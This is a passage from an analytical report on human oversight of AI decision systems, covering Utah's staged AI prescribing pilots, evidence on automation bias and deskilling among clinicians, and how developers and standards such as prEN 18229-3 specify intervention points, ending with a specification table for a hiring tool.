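| 1: first 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription | One physician approves every prescription | Approval step |
| 2: up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews cases afterwards, daily | Later review of all cases |
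| 3: after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | A physician reviews a sample weekly | Later review, mostly of a sample |

The classification is the same under both accounts. Without the doctors, no prescriptions would reach patients in stage 1, but all of them would in stage 2.

The pilot goes straight from approval to later review (level 5 to level 7), with no veto stage in between. An intermediate stage could hold each prescription for a day and release it unless a doctor objected. This would delay treatment slightly, which is probably tolerable for acne, and would show how often doctors object when prescriptions no longer need their approval.

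Whether doctors review prescriptions daily or weekly matters because acne treatment lasts weeks or months. A prescription takes effect when the patient receives it, so a doctor who reads it afterwards is too late to veto it. But a doctor who disagrees the next day can still stop nearly all of the treatment, so prompt review works much like a veto over the rest of the course.

Advance limits apply in all three stages. The app can choose only from treatments that people have approved beforehand, offers no oral medicines and does not cover severe acne. People can revise these limits, as Baum and Laux's definition requires. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds the company to a written proposal and safety protocol, which the parties can amend if all of them sign. In stage 3 the limits are the main protection for most patients,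 because doctors routinely review only a 10% sample of prescriptions.

The company also needs the state's written approval to enter each new stage. State officials therefore take part in the decision to loosen oversight, though not in individual prescriptions. The other conditions ABC News quotes are safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and zero serious adverse events. Stage 1 must last at least four weeks and stage 2 at least eight.

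### What evidence should justify moving on

After stage 1, no one can stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient, so the evidence for ending the stage should show what would have happened without the doctors. An absence of serious adverse events doesn't show this, because the doctors will have blocked any prescription they thought dangerous. A list of the prescriptions they refused or changed, with an estimate of the harm each could have done, would be more useful. The estimates are needed because one rash that the app mistook for acne may matter more than five disagreements over the strength of a cream.

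The agreement rate comes closer to measuring the app, but it depends heavily on the reviewers and rises when they miss errors. Suppose the app chooses wrongly for 8 of the first 100 patients, and the doctors never reject a correct choice. Doctors who catch 7 of the 8 errors agree with the app 93% of the time, so it stays in stage 1. Doctors who are too easily swayed by the app's suggestions and catch only 2 errors agree with it 98% of the time. The app then meets the target for less checking, although 6 patients have received the wrong treatment.

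The company says two physicians review the app's proposal "independently", presumably meaning independently of each other, since both see the proposal. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Nolla's chief medical advisor is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. Stronger evidence would come from doctors outside the company who write their own prescription from the same scan and questionnaire before seeing the app's.

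A hundred patients is also a small sample. If doctors agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, at 95% confidence. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The uncertainty is much greater for smaller groups. If ten of the patients have dark skin and the doctors agree with all ten prescriptions, the disagreement rate for such patients could still be as high as 26%. An app that works from photographs of skin should probably have to meet the target separately for different skin tones.

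Other Utah pilots, which let AI renew existing prescriptions, have stricter requirements. In one, DevStyler reports, the company must exceed 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and then reach 99% over the next 1,000. Another, run by Doctronic, covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a physician check on the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so good results with one kind of medicine can't be used as evidence about another. A lower standard for acne creams is defensible, since a mistake with them usually does less harm than a mistake with a diabetes drug. The smaller number of patients is harder to justify, because a first prescription, unlike most renewals, requires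 a diagnosis.

Doctronic's early results suggest that a system can miss these targets. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals its system recommended in the first five months, which would fall short of even Nolla's target. The sample was small and the judgments came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. The pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors in the loop, though Doctronic's Pavelle said "the AI is still doing all the work".

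The state's own experts also disagree about what is safe enough. In an April 2026 letter, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce acknowledged the next day, in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. Requiring written state approval protects patients more if the officials who give it have to answer such objections first.

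Adverse events become better evidence for Nolla's move from stage 2 to stage 3, because no doctor has filtered the prescriptions beforehand. Even so, zero serious events in 500 patients would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 170. In stage 3 a sample replaces full review, so the company should also have to show that any remaining faults are common enough for a sample to find or obvious enough for patients to report. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 of them share a serious fault. A 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 10, and on average it misses nine. Reviewing every side effect and escalation helps with faults that patients notice, but not with those they don't, such as when a patient uses a mild cream for months on a condition that isn't acne.

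The evidence can also go out of date. If Nolla changes the model during stage 3, the agreement rate from the first few hundred patients was measured on the old version. The cautious course would be to bring back the approval step until doctors have checked the new version in the same way.

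## What an operator must know and be able to do

The Utah pilot measures its app against doctors, so its results depend on how well those doctors notice mistakes. *Ethically Aligned Design* includes IEEE's general principle that developers must specify what operators need to know and operators must meet that specification. This applies beyond legal systems. IEEE adds that people question algorithms less as they get used to them. An operator may not know where a system's data came from or how uncertain its outputs are, and may lack the records or the expertise to find out.

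IEEE asks developers to state what type and level of knowledge each component requires, and then what the whole system requires. A hiring example from Gaube and colleagues suggests why both are necessary. In it, a tool transcribes recorded job interviews and scores applicants on what they said. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. Somebody who understood the transcription and the scoring separately might still not realise that an applicant could lose the job because of a bad microphone.

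Developers should also limit what novices can do, for instance by letting a new recruiter read scores but not change the cut-off. They should tell affected people what the operator does, what competence this takes and what an operator's mistake could lead to, in terms the general public can understand. For the tool that scores written applications, this would mean telling applicants that nobody reads applications scoring below 70. The deploying organisation should write a policy on who may operate the system, what training they need, how to measure performance and when an operator might have to override an output.

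IEEE lets operators rely on other people's expertise if they arrange access to it before they start. This works well for setting a cut-off, because a manager can spend a week on it with a statistician. It works less well for a recruiter with 200 applications to read, who will call an expert only if something looks wrong and so must be able to notice problems without help.

### Four parts of competence

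IEEE's notion of competence ranges from "intuitive" use guided by good design to fluency in statistics. It helps to separate knowledge of the subject, knowledge of the particular system, statistical skill, and judgment about when to override the system, because an operator can be strong in one and weak in another.

A recruiter who knows nursing can tell a strong nurse's application from a padded one. NIST, the US standards institute, puts most weight on this kind of knowledge in guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.4*. It says that such experts often won't need to know machine learning, and that the challenge is to use their expertise instead of replacing it. IEEE goes further and wants operators to understand how a system reaches its decisions. The two positions are closer if one separates knowledge of AI in general from knowledge of the system the operator is using. The recruiter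 doesn't need a course on neural networks, but has to know that the interview tool misrecognizes speech from poor microphones. That knowledge has to come from the developer or from careful testing, and a software update can make it outdated.

The person who checks the rejections needs statistical skill most, and faces the same problem as the lawyer with the discarded documents. If an auditor reads a random sample of 60 rejected applications and finds 3 that deserved an interview, the estimate is about 90 wrong rejections a month, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 250.

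IEEE considers it even more important that operators know when to question a system and when to overrule it. Overruling it too often is also a mistake. Suppose the hiring tool makes the right decision on 90% of applications, and the recruiter, working alone, on 80%. If the recruiter overrides the tool every time they disagree, the final decisions are the same as the recruiter's own, and accuracy falls to 80%. Overriding helps only where the recruiter is likely to be more reliable than the tool, such as when a transcript is garbled or the tool doesn't recognise a foreign qualification. Recognising these cases takes knowledge of both the job and the tool, so a general instruction to be critical of AI is probably not much use.

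### What a competent person still needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person who oversees an AI system is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that the person can really change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it;
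- self-control, meaning that the person can choose an action and carry it out, which someone exhausted or bored into inattention may be unable to do;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

They deliberately leave competence off the list. In their view, an incompetent person will probably fail to meet the conditions, but a competent person can fail too. For example, an expert recruiter has no causal power if the software discards their corrections. Gaube and colleagues instead include skill in what they call oversight capability, along with authority, willingness, a correct understanding of the current situation and coordination with other overseers. The difference matters little in practice, because on either account training recruiters solves only part of the problem.

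Training can't give operators more time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of test answers in their own fields. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer for which the system tended to give too many points. These are impressions from four small groups, so they don't establish which approach catches the most errors, but they suggest that people who know a subject well may still not know how to divide their attention when they oversee an AI system.

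Operators may be unwilling to intervene for reasons unrelated to their character. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates to interview. If the tool has undervalued some applicants, correcting this means inviting people who look weaker on paper, and a manager whose own success depends on the quality of the interviewees has a reason not to. Paperwork may have a similar effect. If every override requires a written report, an operator who doubts an output but can't easily explain why may let it pass. Gaube and colleagues also analyzed the interview tool and found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

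### Different profiles for the hiring tool

People who intervene in the tool that scores written applications need different competences at different points. For each point, the table gives the competence that seems most important, a mistake that someone without it might make, and what else the person needs.

| Intervention point | Most important competence | Likely mistake without it | What else the person needs |
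|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use the tool (senior manager) | Knowing what good evidence of accuracy looks like | Buying it because a demonstration went well | Test results from the developer, and power to refuse |
| Choosing training data (developer's staff) | Knowing how past hiring worked and whom it excluded | Treating past decisions as proof of merit | Recruiters to consult, and records of how hires turned out |
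| Setting the cut-off (manager) | Statistics, and how scores relate to performance in the job | Choosing 70 because it gives a shortlist of convenient length | Earlier months' results, and authority to change the number |
| Reading the shortlist (recruiter) | Knowledge of the job and of the tool's faults | Reading the rest of the application as support for the score | Enough time, and permission to depart from the ranking |
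| Checking rejected applications (auditor) | Knowledge of the job, and sampling | Reading only those that just missed the cut-off | Access to rejected applications, and no hiring target to meet |
| Watching results over time (technician and compliance officer) | Spotting drift and differences between groups | Missing a fault that no single application reveals | Data on groups of applicants, and power to stop the tool |

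The manager who sets the cut-off affects more applicants than the recruiter does and needs to know more statistics, but an employer that thinks of the recruiter as the human in the process will probably train the recruiter first. In the interview tool that Gaube and colleagues describe, the roles also differ in authority. The hiring manager can ignore a score and assess the applicant independently, while the technician and the compliance officer can switch the scoring off. IEEE's advice to arrange access to experts is most useful in a small firm, where one person may do all of this.

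### The comparison with pilots and surgeons

IEEE's comparison with pilots and surgeons sets a high standard. To hold a licence, pilots must pass examinations on an agreed list of tasks and further checks during their careers. They also qualify for particular types of aircraft. Surgeons have agreed procedures and examinations too, but how often they are re-examined varies more between countries.

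Some of this exists for people who operate AI, mostly in professions that already had it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on using AI safely in endoscopy, the examination of the gut with a camera. Recruiters who use scoring software seem to have nothing comparable. The NIST guidance suggests that organisations develop procedures to certify people to operate a system within a defined context of use, similar to a pilot's qualification for one type of aircraft. This is only a suggestion, and each organisation would set its own examination. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not prescribe an examination. Recurrent checks of how well people work with and without AI are mostly still proposals.

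A licence for AI operators might not work as well as a pilot's. A developer can change a model overnight, leaving the operator certified for a system that no longer exists. Operators also get poorer feedback. A pilot soon finds out about a bad landing, but a recruiter never learns that a rejected applicant did well elsewhere. Even good feedback may not be enough. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, physicians struggled to learn from patients' outcomes that contradicted the AI's suggestions. Nobody had told them whether the system had been validated, and they may have assumed it had.

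AI operators do many different jobs, so one licence for all of them would have to test general knowledge about AI, which is probably less useful than knowing a particular tool's faults. It seems better to add a test on the specific system to the qualifications people already hold. Gaube and colleagues describe something close to this in air traffic control, where the controllers are highly trained in managing traffic and have also had some training on the known limitations of their AI tools.

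### Evidence on expertise

Experts resist wrong outputs better than novices do, but still not well. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

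| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience improved accuracy by about 26 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong, but by less than 3 when it was right. A hospital that judged its radiologists mainly on cases the system gets right would conclude that expertise hardly matters. Even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez points out that real systems err far less often than this simulated one and that no patient's health depended on the ratings, so the figures can't be carried over to practice. They may not be exaggerated, though, because people have more reason to suspect a system that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40 than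 one that is wrong in 1 out of 100.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. Without AI suggestions, both groups did better on the same questions and did not differ significantly from each other, so the tutors' expertise gave them a modest advantage in resisting bad advice. A review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that incorrect AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies.

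Expertise is even harder to apply when the system misses something, because there is no suggestion to overrule. Sánchez describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its designers had deliberately included many AI errors. But the readers were professionals, and training them only to question the AI's marks would not address this kind of mistake.

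### Evidence on training

The most direct test of training so far took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot.

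Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages probably understate the harm of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, reasoning scores in those cases were about 28 points lower.

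The trial can't establish whether the course helped. As Sánchez notes, every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or far more. The trial does show that 20 hours of good general training doesn't make physicians safe from a chatbot's mistakes.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. In Sterz and colleagues' terms,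 the researchers had improved epistemic access for physicians who had already been trained. However, if the other models all share the chatbot's mistake, the light is green, which gives the physician another reason to accept the mistaken recommendation.

Studies that do compare trained people with others often measure something easier. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. Those who did it rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 against 51.4 on the study's scale). Feeling more literate may or may not help people notice wrong answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* offers a more hopeful reading of some recent medical work, which suggests that AI may help physicians more when they have had such training. That is compatible with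 the Pakistani result, since a course could teach people to make better use of good advice without teaching them to recognise bad advice.

Training that includes the system's errors looks more promising than general courses. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors in training became better at identifying them later. For the hiring tool, this would mean giving recruiters real applications that the tool had scored wrongly and asking them to find the error before telling them what it was.

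### Losing skill through using AI

Operators can also lose competence they once had. Gaube and colleagues call it a central dilemma that using an AI system may erode the expertise people need to oversee it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, whose figures Sánchez reports. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during examinations. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after, all performed by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

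The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the two periods. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who gave several reasons for caution about blaming AI alone. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed it to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials should come next. They also pointed to aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying.

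In one of the letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a different interpretation. They use the term skill reallocation for what happens when a tool reliably takes over part of a task and people practise that part less and turn their attention to other things. They consider this harmless as long as the institution preserves the skills people need when the tool fails or misleads them. They therefore want hospitals to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off, and to audit performance with and without it separately. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried about trainees, who may learn to look for the software's marks and never develop a systematic search of their own.

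A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
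|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors performed about as well after the AI phase as before it. For the experienced doctors, the group the Polish study examined, the trial is less reassuring than it looks. Its margin of uncertainty allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, where a lapse in attention might show first.

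Pedersen and colleagues emphasise another difference: they tested doctors after removing the software, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. The loss may therefore disappear once people go back to working unaided. This is less reassuring for human oversight than for a hospital that gives up its AI, because people who oversee a system normally work with it every day, as the Polish doctors did.

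The evidence doesn't show how fast operators lose skill, or whether most of them do, but it suggests that a single test at the start is inadequate. IEEE asks operators to secure the necessary competence before they operate a system, and that requirement should continue for as long as they operate it. Results from ordinary work are a poor way to check an individual's competence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one in a single doctor, a hospital would need roughly 800 of that doctor's unaided colonoscopies from before the change and 800 from after. Most of the Norwegian doctors did between 70 and 325 in the first phase. Test cases with known answers need far fewer people and patients, and can include errors that the system seldom makes.

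The recruiter in the hiring example may be losing skill too. Someone who reads only applications that scored 70 or more gradually forgets what the other 90% look like, and so has less to compare the shortlist with. Every few months, and after each update to the tool, the employer could give the recruiter a mixed batch of applications without scores to test whether they can still judge applications unaided. A second batch, in which some of the scores are wrong, would test whether they still notice the tool's mistakes.

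## How a developer documents intervention points

To test its recruiter on applications that the hiring tool scored wrongly, an employer needs to know what the tool tends to get wrong. The developer is usually best placed to find out, and IEEE asks developers to state what operators must know and do. If the developer writes only that "a qualified person should supervise the tool", a recruiter can't tell which applications to look at, how soon, or what happens to the rest.

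### What a specification has to contain

A usable specification answers ten questions about each intervention point:

1. Risk scenario: what could go wrong, and for whom?
2. Point of action: at which step can a person prevent or correct it?
3. Role: who acts, and do they approve, veto, review later or set limits in advance?
4. Information: what does the person see, and in what order?
5. Time: how long does the person have before it is too late?
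6. Actions: what can the person do to the output or the system?
7. Competence: what must the person know and be able to do?
8. Maximum workload: how many cases can one person handle properly?
9. Fallback: what does the system do if nobody acts?
10. Record: what does the system store about the person's decision?

The risk scenario comes first because most of the other answers depend on it. If the tool may undervalue foreign nursing qualifications, the reviewer has to know those qualifications and see the certificate. If the tool may become less accurate over the year, the reviewer needs monthly totals instead.

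Simple arithmetic can show that some specifications won't work. A person can act in time only if

*T* ≥ *t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act),

where *T* is the time between the first sign of a problem and the harm. Suppose the tool holds each rejection for two days, and the recruiter opens the queue on Mondays. A rejection produced on Tuesday goes out on Thursday, so the recruiter has a button that could stop it but doesn't look in time to press it.

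A reviewer's time similarly limits how many cases they can review. Reviewing a shortlist of 200 applications at six minutes each takes 20 hours. A recruiter with only ten hours will read twice as fast or leave half unread, unless the specification provides for a second recruiter. DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand* advises organisations to ask how many outputs a person must review, how long each review takes, and what happens when the reviewer is unavailable.

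The last of these questions concerns the fallback, which also determines whether the reviewer has an approval step or only a veto.

### The draft European standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, to help developers comply with the AI Act. The clause texts are not freely available. The German standards institute, DIN, sells the draft from €105.20 and openly publishes only the table of contents, on its page *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its British counterpart, BSI, links to the draft for reading and comment on a page also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*. The table of contents shows which subjects the drafters thought a developer must deal with, but not how strict the requirements are.

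The main clause begins with risk scenarios, followed by "reaction timeframe" and then the selection and documentation of measures. This order makes sense because a developer who doesn't know how much time a person has can't tell which measure would work. Another heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The next, "Overload and conflict", presumably covers too many cases for one person and duties or decisions that clash. The last heading in this group covers the review of who has which oversight task.

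The draft has three categories of measures, and their names suggest that they differ in what prompts a person to look:

- Retrospective review: an auditor reads a sample of last month's rejections.
- Alert-triggered intervention: the tool flags a certificate it cannot read, and the recruiter checks it.
- Continuous monitoring: somebody watches the scores as they come in.

Alerts take the least effort of the three, but they catch only problems that someone foresaw. A specification that relies on alerts alone would miss an unforeseen bias, such as one against people with career breaks.

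None of these categories corresponds exactly to an approval step. The closest heading, "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", is in a separate clause on remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in a crowd. It suggests that the system must withhold a match until people have reviewed it. That clause also has headings on the reviewers' independence and competence. A developer of a hiring tool may therefore have to decide, with little help from the standard, whether a rejection should wait for human review.

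Other headings deal with measures that the developer leaves to the deploying organisation. The AI Act allows this. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight may consist of safeguards built into the system, controls that the deploying organisation applies, or both. Suppose the software company knows that its tool misreads foreign certificates. It can make the tool hold those applications, or it can write in the manual that the employer should check them. The manual entry costs the company almost nothing, but it works only if the employer has the staff to do the checks. The draft has one heading on the conditions for leaving measures to the deploying organisation and another on "limitations on residual risk". If the section on residual risk limits how much risk a developer may pass on, it could be one of the most useful parts of the standard.

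The draft then lists four functions that let a person intervene. The first three names come from the AI Act. For the hiring tool they could mean the following:

| Function | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Disregard | The recruiter puts the score aside and judges the application alone |
| Override | The recruiter changes a rejection to an invitation before it goes out |
| Reverse | The employer withdraws a rejection it has already sent and reopens the application |
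| Safe state transition | The tool stops and holds every decision it has not yet sent |

The reverse function is probably the easiest for developers to neglect, because a button can reverse a rejection only if the tool has kept the application and the employer still has an interview to offer.

What counts as a safe state depends on the task. A hiring tool can stop, but aircraft in flight can't. In the air traffic control case that Gaube and colleagues describe, many organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every plane.

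The draft ends with headings on the instructions for use, which go to the deploying organisation, and the technical documentation, which authorities use to assess the system. The answers to the ten questions belong in the instructions because the employer has to act on them. The evidence for those answers, such as trials showing that a review takes six minutes, fits better in the technical documentation.

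Developers should treat all this as provisional, because DIN still lists the document as a draft after its public enquiry ended on 7 October 2026. The final version could follow quickly, because CEN and CENELEC have allowed AI standards to go straight to publication after a positive vote, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. A related quality management standard is further along. The Commission announced on 19 October that the EU's Official Journal had cited it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

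The scope of the oversight standard has also changed. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026) listed Part 3 as covering both transparency and human oversight, but by August the title mentioned only human oversight. Part 1 once covered all of this, but the title page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that it now covers only logging.

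Outsiders have had little chance to follow these changes. The trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman called for more openness in how AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters particularly for human oversight because recruiters, nurses and benefit officials know how many cases a person can check in an hour, but few of them sit on standards committees.

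### ISO/IEC 42105 and NIST's framework

ISO/IEC is also preparing an international standard on the same subject. The draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), applies to all types of organisation and, according to its published scope, to the whole life of a system. It extends an earlier specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. The public enquiry ended on 16 February 2026, and this draft is also for sale.

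The European draft contains requirements and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The international draft offers guidance, so an employer could use it to organise its own part of the work, but it would be a weaker basis for holding a developer to a particular reaction time.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary US guide. According to Speeki's *Human oversight in the age of AI agents*, its item MAP 3.5 requires organisations to define, assess and document their human oversight processes, and GOVERN 2.1 requires clear, documented roles and lines of communication. A third item, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-3.2*, recommends distinguishing people who oversee a system from people who use it, and setting proficiency standards for both. It also suggests questions for the organisation to answer in writing, such as how it assesses whether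 staff have the skills and resources for their duties.

NIST's questions help a company's management check that somebody is responsible for oversight. But an employer could answer every question in GOVERN 3.2 without stating how many applications a recruiter reads in a day or what happens to the ones left over. A specification has to include such details so that the person responsible knows what to do.

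### A template filled in for insulin delivery

Gaube and colleagues offer a more practical form, developed at a 2025 research seminar and tried out on four uses of AI. It has three parts. The first describes the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and their organisation. The second describes the oversight: its goals, the supporting technology, the overseers and the organisation around them. The third lists overseers' four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Users complete the second and third parts separately for people who act on single outputs, people who watch the system over time, and people who enforce rules. Users may skip whatever doesn't apply to them.

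One of the four cases is automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm predicts future levels, and a pump delivers insulin. The system adjusts the background supply by itself, often while the user sleeps. For meals, it recommends a dose after the user estimates the carbohydrates.

The overseer here is usually the patient, and sometimes a parent or school nurse. The completed template lists what they see and hear (trend arrows, the amount of insulin still active, alarms that grow louder) and what they can do, including overriding a dose, changing targets and switching to manual control. Clinicians review the stored data later and adjust the settings.

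The completed form shows details that "the patient supervises the pump" would hide. One device combines all four kinds of intervention. The patient approves meal doses and can stop the background supply, while a clinician reviews past results and sets future limits. The form also lists ways the alarms can fail, including inaccurate sensors. The algorithm relies on the same sensor, so a wrong reading can cause a wrong dose and also keep the alarm from sounding. The patient's independent evidence is physical symptoms, such as shakiness or sweating, which a sleeping patient may not notice. A developer who sees this in the form might add a second sensor or a strict limit on night-time doses.

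The template is less helpful on quantities. It has entries for how often people monitor and for limited resources, but no separate ones for the maximum workload or for what happens if nobody responds. The effect is visible in the completed form for the interview-scoring tool, which lists limited time as a risk but does not specify how much time the hiring manager has. Its protocol for deciding when to intervene refers overseers to their training, duties and "own discretion". Many workplaces do operate this way, but a new hiring manager would learn little from the protocol about when to set a score aside.

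### Spain's guide: benefit grants and an insulin pump

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, gives more concrete measures in a non-binding guide it revised in December 2025. The guide uses two invented examples: a smart insulin pump and a system that proposes social benefits for families.

In the benefits example, the system proposes an amount and a public official validates each one against the family's economic and social circumstances. The official is also told how often the system's predictions of social exclusion came true and how consistently it treats similar families. A family whose application fails gets a plain-language explanation, including the circumstances in which the system would have accepted it. The explanation also helps oversight, because a family can recognise a wrong income figure that an official would have no reason to doubt.

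In the insulin example, the system proposes a dose and a doctor confirms or adjusts it before the patient takes it. The guide then adds measures that apply to both systems:

- The system records both what it proposed and what the responsible person finally did.
- Somebody can switch the system off immediately, and the organisation has a plan for continuing the work without it.
- The developer builds a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes in a test environment, so that the organisation can see whether staff notice them.
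- Staff receive training with an assessment, and in the insulin example the organisation pays special attention to this when the data or the model changes.

The record of both decisions is easy to keep and is probably the most valuable item. Without it, the files of an official who corrected 30 amounts last month would look the same as those of an official who corrected none.

AESIA generally recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. The two accounts of insulin delivery show why a specification needs an entry for time. A doctor can confirm a dose that the patient will take later in the day, but not each adjustment of a pump like the one Gaube and colleagues describe, which changes the supply through the night. A developer who copied AESIA's measure for such a pump would promise an approval step that nobody could carry out. AESIA warns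 that its examples are not specifications for real products.

The benefits example has a similar gap, because the guide does not limit how many grants one official may validate in a day. Above some number, an official who validates grants "one by one" is no longer examining each case.

### A specification for the hiring tool

The table below gives a complete specification for the tool that scores written applications. It uses the earlier figures of 2,000 applications and 200 shortlisted candidates a month, and the assumption that the tool flags 90 of the 1,800 rejections as possible misreadings.

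| | Setting the cut-off | Reading the shortlist | Checking flagged rejections | Sampling other rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scenario | The cut-off excludes many suitable applicants | A high score leads the recruiter to overlook a weak application | The tool has misread a foreign qualification or a damaged file | The tool marks down a group, such as people with career breaks, without any visible sign |
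| Point of action | Before a vacancy opens | Before any invitation goes out | Before the rejection goes out | Monthly, after rejections have gone out |
| Role | Manager; advance limit | Recruiter; approval step | Recruiter; approval step | Auditor independent of the manager; later review |
| Information | Job performance of past hires by score, errors found in samples, results by group | The application first, the score after the recruiter has recorded a view | The application, the original document and the reason for the flag | Full applications, without scores |
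| Time | One week | Ten working days | Five working days | Ten working days from the end of the month |
| Actions | Set the cut-off, or refuse automatic rejection | Invite, decline, report a wrong score | Confirm the rejection, move to the shortlist, ask the applicant for a document | Reopen an application, stop all automatic rejections |
| Competence | Statistics, and how scores relate to performance | The job, and the tool's known faults | Foreign qualifications, and the tool's known faults | The job, and random sampling |
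| Maximum workload | Five vacancies a month | 200 a month at 6 minutes each (20 hours) | 90 a month at 10 minutes each (15 hours) | 150 a month at 6 minutes each (15 hours) |
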